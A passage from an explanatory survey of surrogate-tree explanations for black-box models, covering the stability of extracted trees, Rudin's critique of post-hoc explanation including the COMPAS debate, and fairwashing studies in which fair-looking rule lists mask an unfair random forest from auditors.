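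P(T(x) = T*(x)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where x comes from the distribution that the algorithm samples. The theorem assumes that this distribution has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded range, and that no two splits tie for the best.

The theorem doesn't give the required n or bound how much T* can differ from the network. In a continuous version of the example with the doctor's grade, T* splits on the grade first, so larger samples would make this misleading split more certain.

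In practice, the trees became more stable as n increased but still varied. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them node by node. With n = 2,000, an average of 52% of the nodes matched between two trees, compared with 22% for an older method. With n = 20,000, the figures were 67% and 25%.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, let the data determine the sample size. At each node, their algorithm generates cases by adding noise to real ones, labels them with the model, and finds the best split. For each rival split, it estimates the probability p that a fresh sample would prefer the rival. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit α, it generates more cases. For a single rival, the required number is about

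n′ = n·(Z_α / Z_p)²,

where a standard normal variable exceeds Z_p with probability p. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, a rival with p = 0.3 requires about 6,000 cases, and a closer rival with p = 0.45 requires about 104,000.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a random forest trained on 1,000 simulated observations of five features. They extracted 100 trees at each of three caps on the number of generated cases per node. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the cap made little difference. But all 100 trees had the same structure only when the cap was a million. At the lower caps, a tree's structure and any importance scores based on it therefore depended partly on chance, despite the tree's high fidelity to the forest.

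They also extracted trees from a forest that diagnosed severe depression from an 88-item questionnaire, with data from 836 patients. The main tree needed at most five answers and agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 generated cases per split, 86 of 100 runs produced this tree.

The test limits the chance that new generated cases would change a particular split. This limit relies on a large-sample approximation and doesn't hold at nodes that reach the cap. It also applies to each node separately, not to the whole tree. If each of 15 splits had an independent 10% chance of changing, a second run would reproduce the whole tree only 21% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how the tree would change if the forest were trained on a new sample of patients.

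An FDR bound limits false selections, whereas the tree guarantees cover only whether the algorithm would produce the same tree again. A tree with a single split on the doctor's grade could be perfectly reproducible even though the network does not use that grade.

An analyst could get an FDR bound for the network itself by applying the knockoff filter to new cases, with the network's predictions as the response. Every feature the network ignores is then null, so with valid knockoffs and the knockoff+ cutoff, the usual bound would limit the expected share of ignored features among those selected. The scores could come from a tree grown on the features and knockoffs together. In the example, the grade's knockoff would match the vote as often as the grade does, so the tree would be equally likely to split on either.

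### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should not rest on a black box with a separate explanation. She reasons that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the original would be unnecessary. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so users can't trust it.

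This argument is not decisive. An analyst who can run both models can see where they disagree. NN2Rules achieves perfect fidelity for small networks with categorical inputs, and according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer can convert any tree ensemble into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. But a tree with thousands of leaves explains little, and if the tree is short enough to read, Rudin can reply that people should use it instead of the ensemble.

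Her second, stronger argument is that a proxy can make almost the same predictions as a model while using completely different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both of those features correlate with race, so a proxy could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule about race.

Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race may only have made up for the linear model's poor fit to the other features. She doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, but her criticism of the inference is correct, for the same reason as in the x2 example.

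Rudin suggests calling such proxies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would be more accurate, but a defendant would still not know which features determined his score. She mainly recommends using interpretable models from the start. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

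Bastani and colleagues say that interpretable models often sacrifice accuracy, while Rudin calls it a myth that they have to, especially when the data are tables of meaningful features. Her example supports this for predicting rearrest, but it can't show that the same is true of every task. Her recommendation to use interpretable models also doesn't help an outside auditor who has to examine a model that someone else chose.

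Some owners of interpretable models want to keep them secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes explanations that reveal only part of such a model but never contradict it. On three credit data sets, the model gave a positive prediction for every new case that matched an explanation of a positive prediction. Explanations from LIME, a popular local method, had a false positive rate of 19.78% on one of these data sets. This supports Rudin's view that reliable explanations should come from the model itself.

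### Fair proxies for unfair models

A company could also choose a misleading proxy on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that rule lists can imitate an unfair random forest while appearing much fairer. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' shares of favourable predictions. They also ranked the features of both models with an auditing tool that needs only the models' predictions.

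| Data | Fidelity | Gap in forest | Gap in rule list | Sensitive feature's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 | gender: 2nd in forest, last in rule list |
| Rearrest | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 | race: 5th in forest, 13th in rule list |

The income result is a serious warning. The rearrest result is a weaker one, because an auditor should already distrust a proxy that disagrees with the model on a quarter of cases.

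Requiring higher fidelity would not remove the risk. Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up a third of all cases and the gap is 0.13. A proxy can close the gap by changing 13% of the predictions for this group, which is 4.3% of all predictions. It would then appear fair and still have a fidelity of 95.7%.

Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group the rule list was meant to convince, which might have helped auditors detect the deception. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading proxies can also work for new people and even for other models, so they expect detection to be difficult. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity proxies. If that range runs from near zero to large, a single fair-looking proxy is no evidence that the model is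 fair.

An auditor who can query the model can measure the gap without a proxy by comparing the model's decisions for the two groups. She can then change the sensitive feature in individual cases to see whether the decision changes. Both tests require the company to give her access to the model it uses for real decisions.
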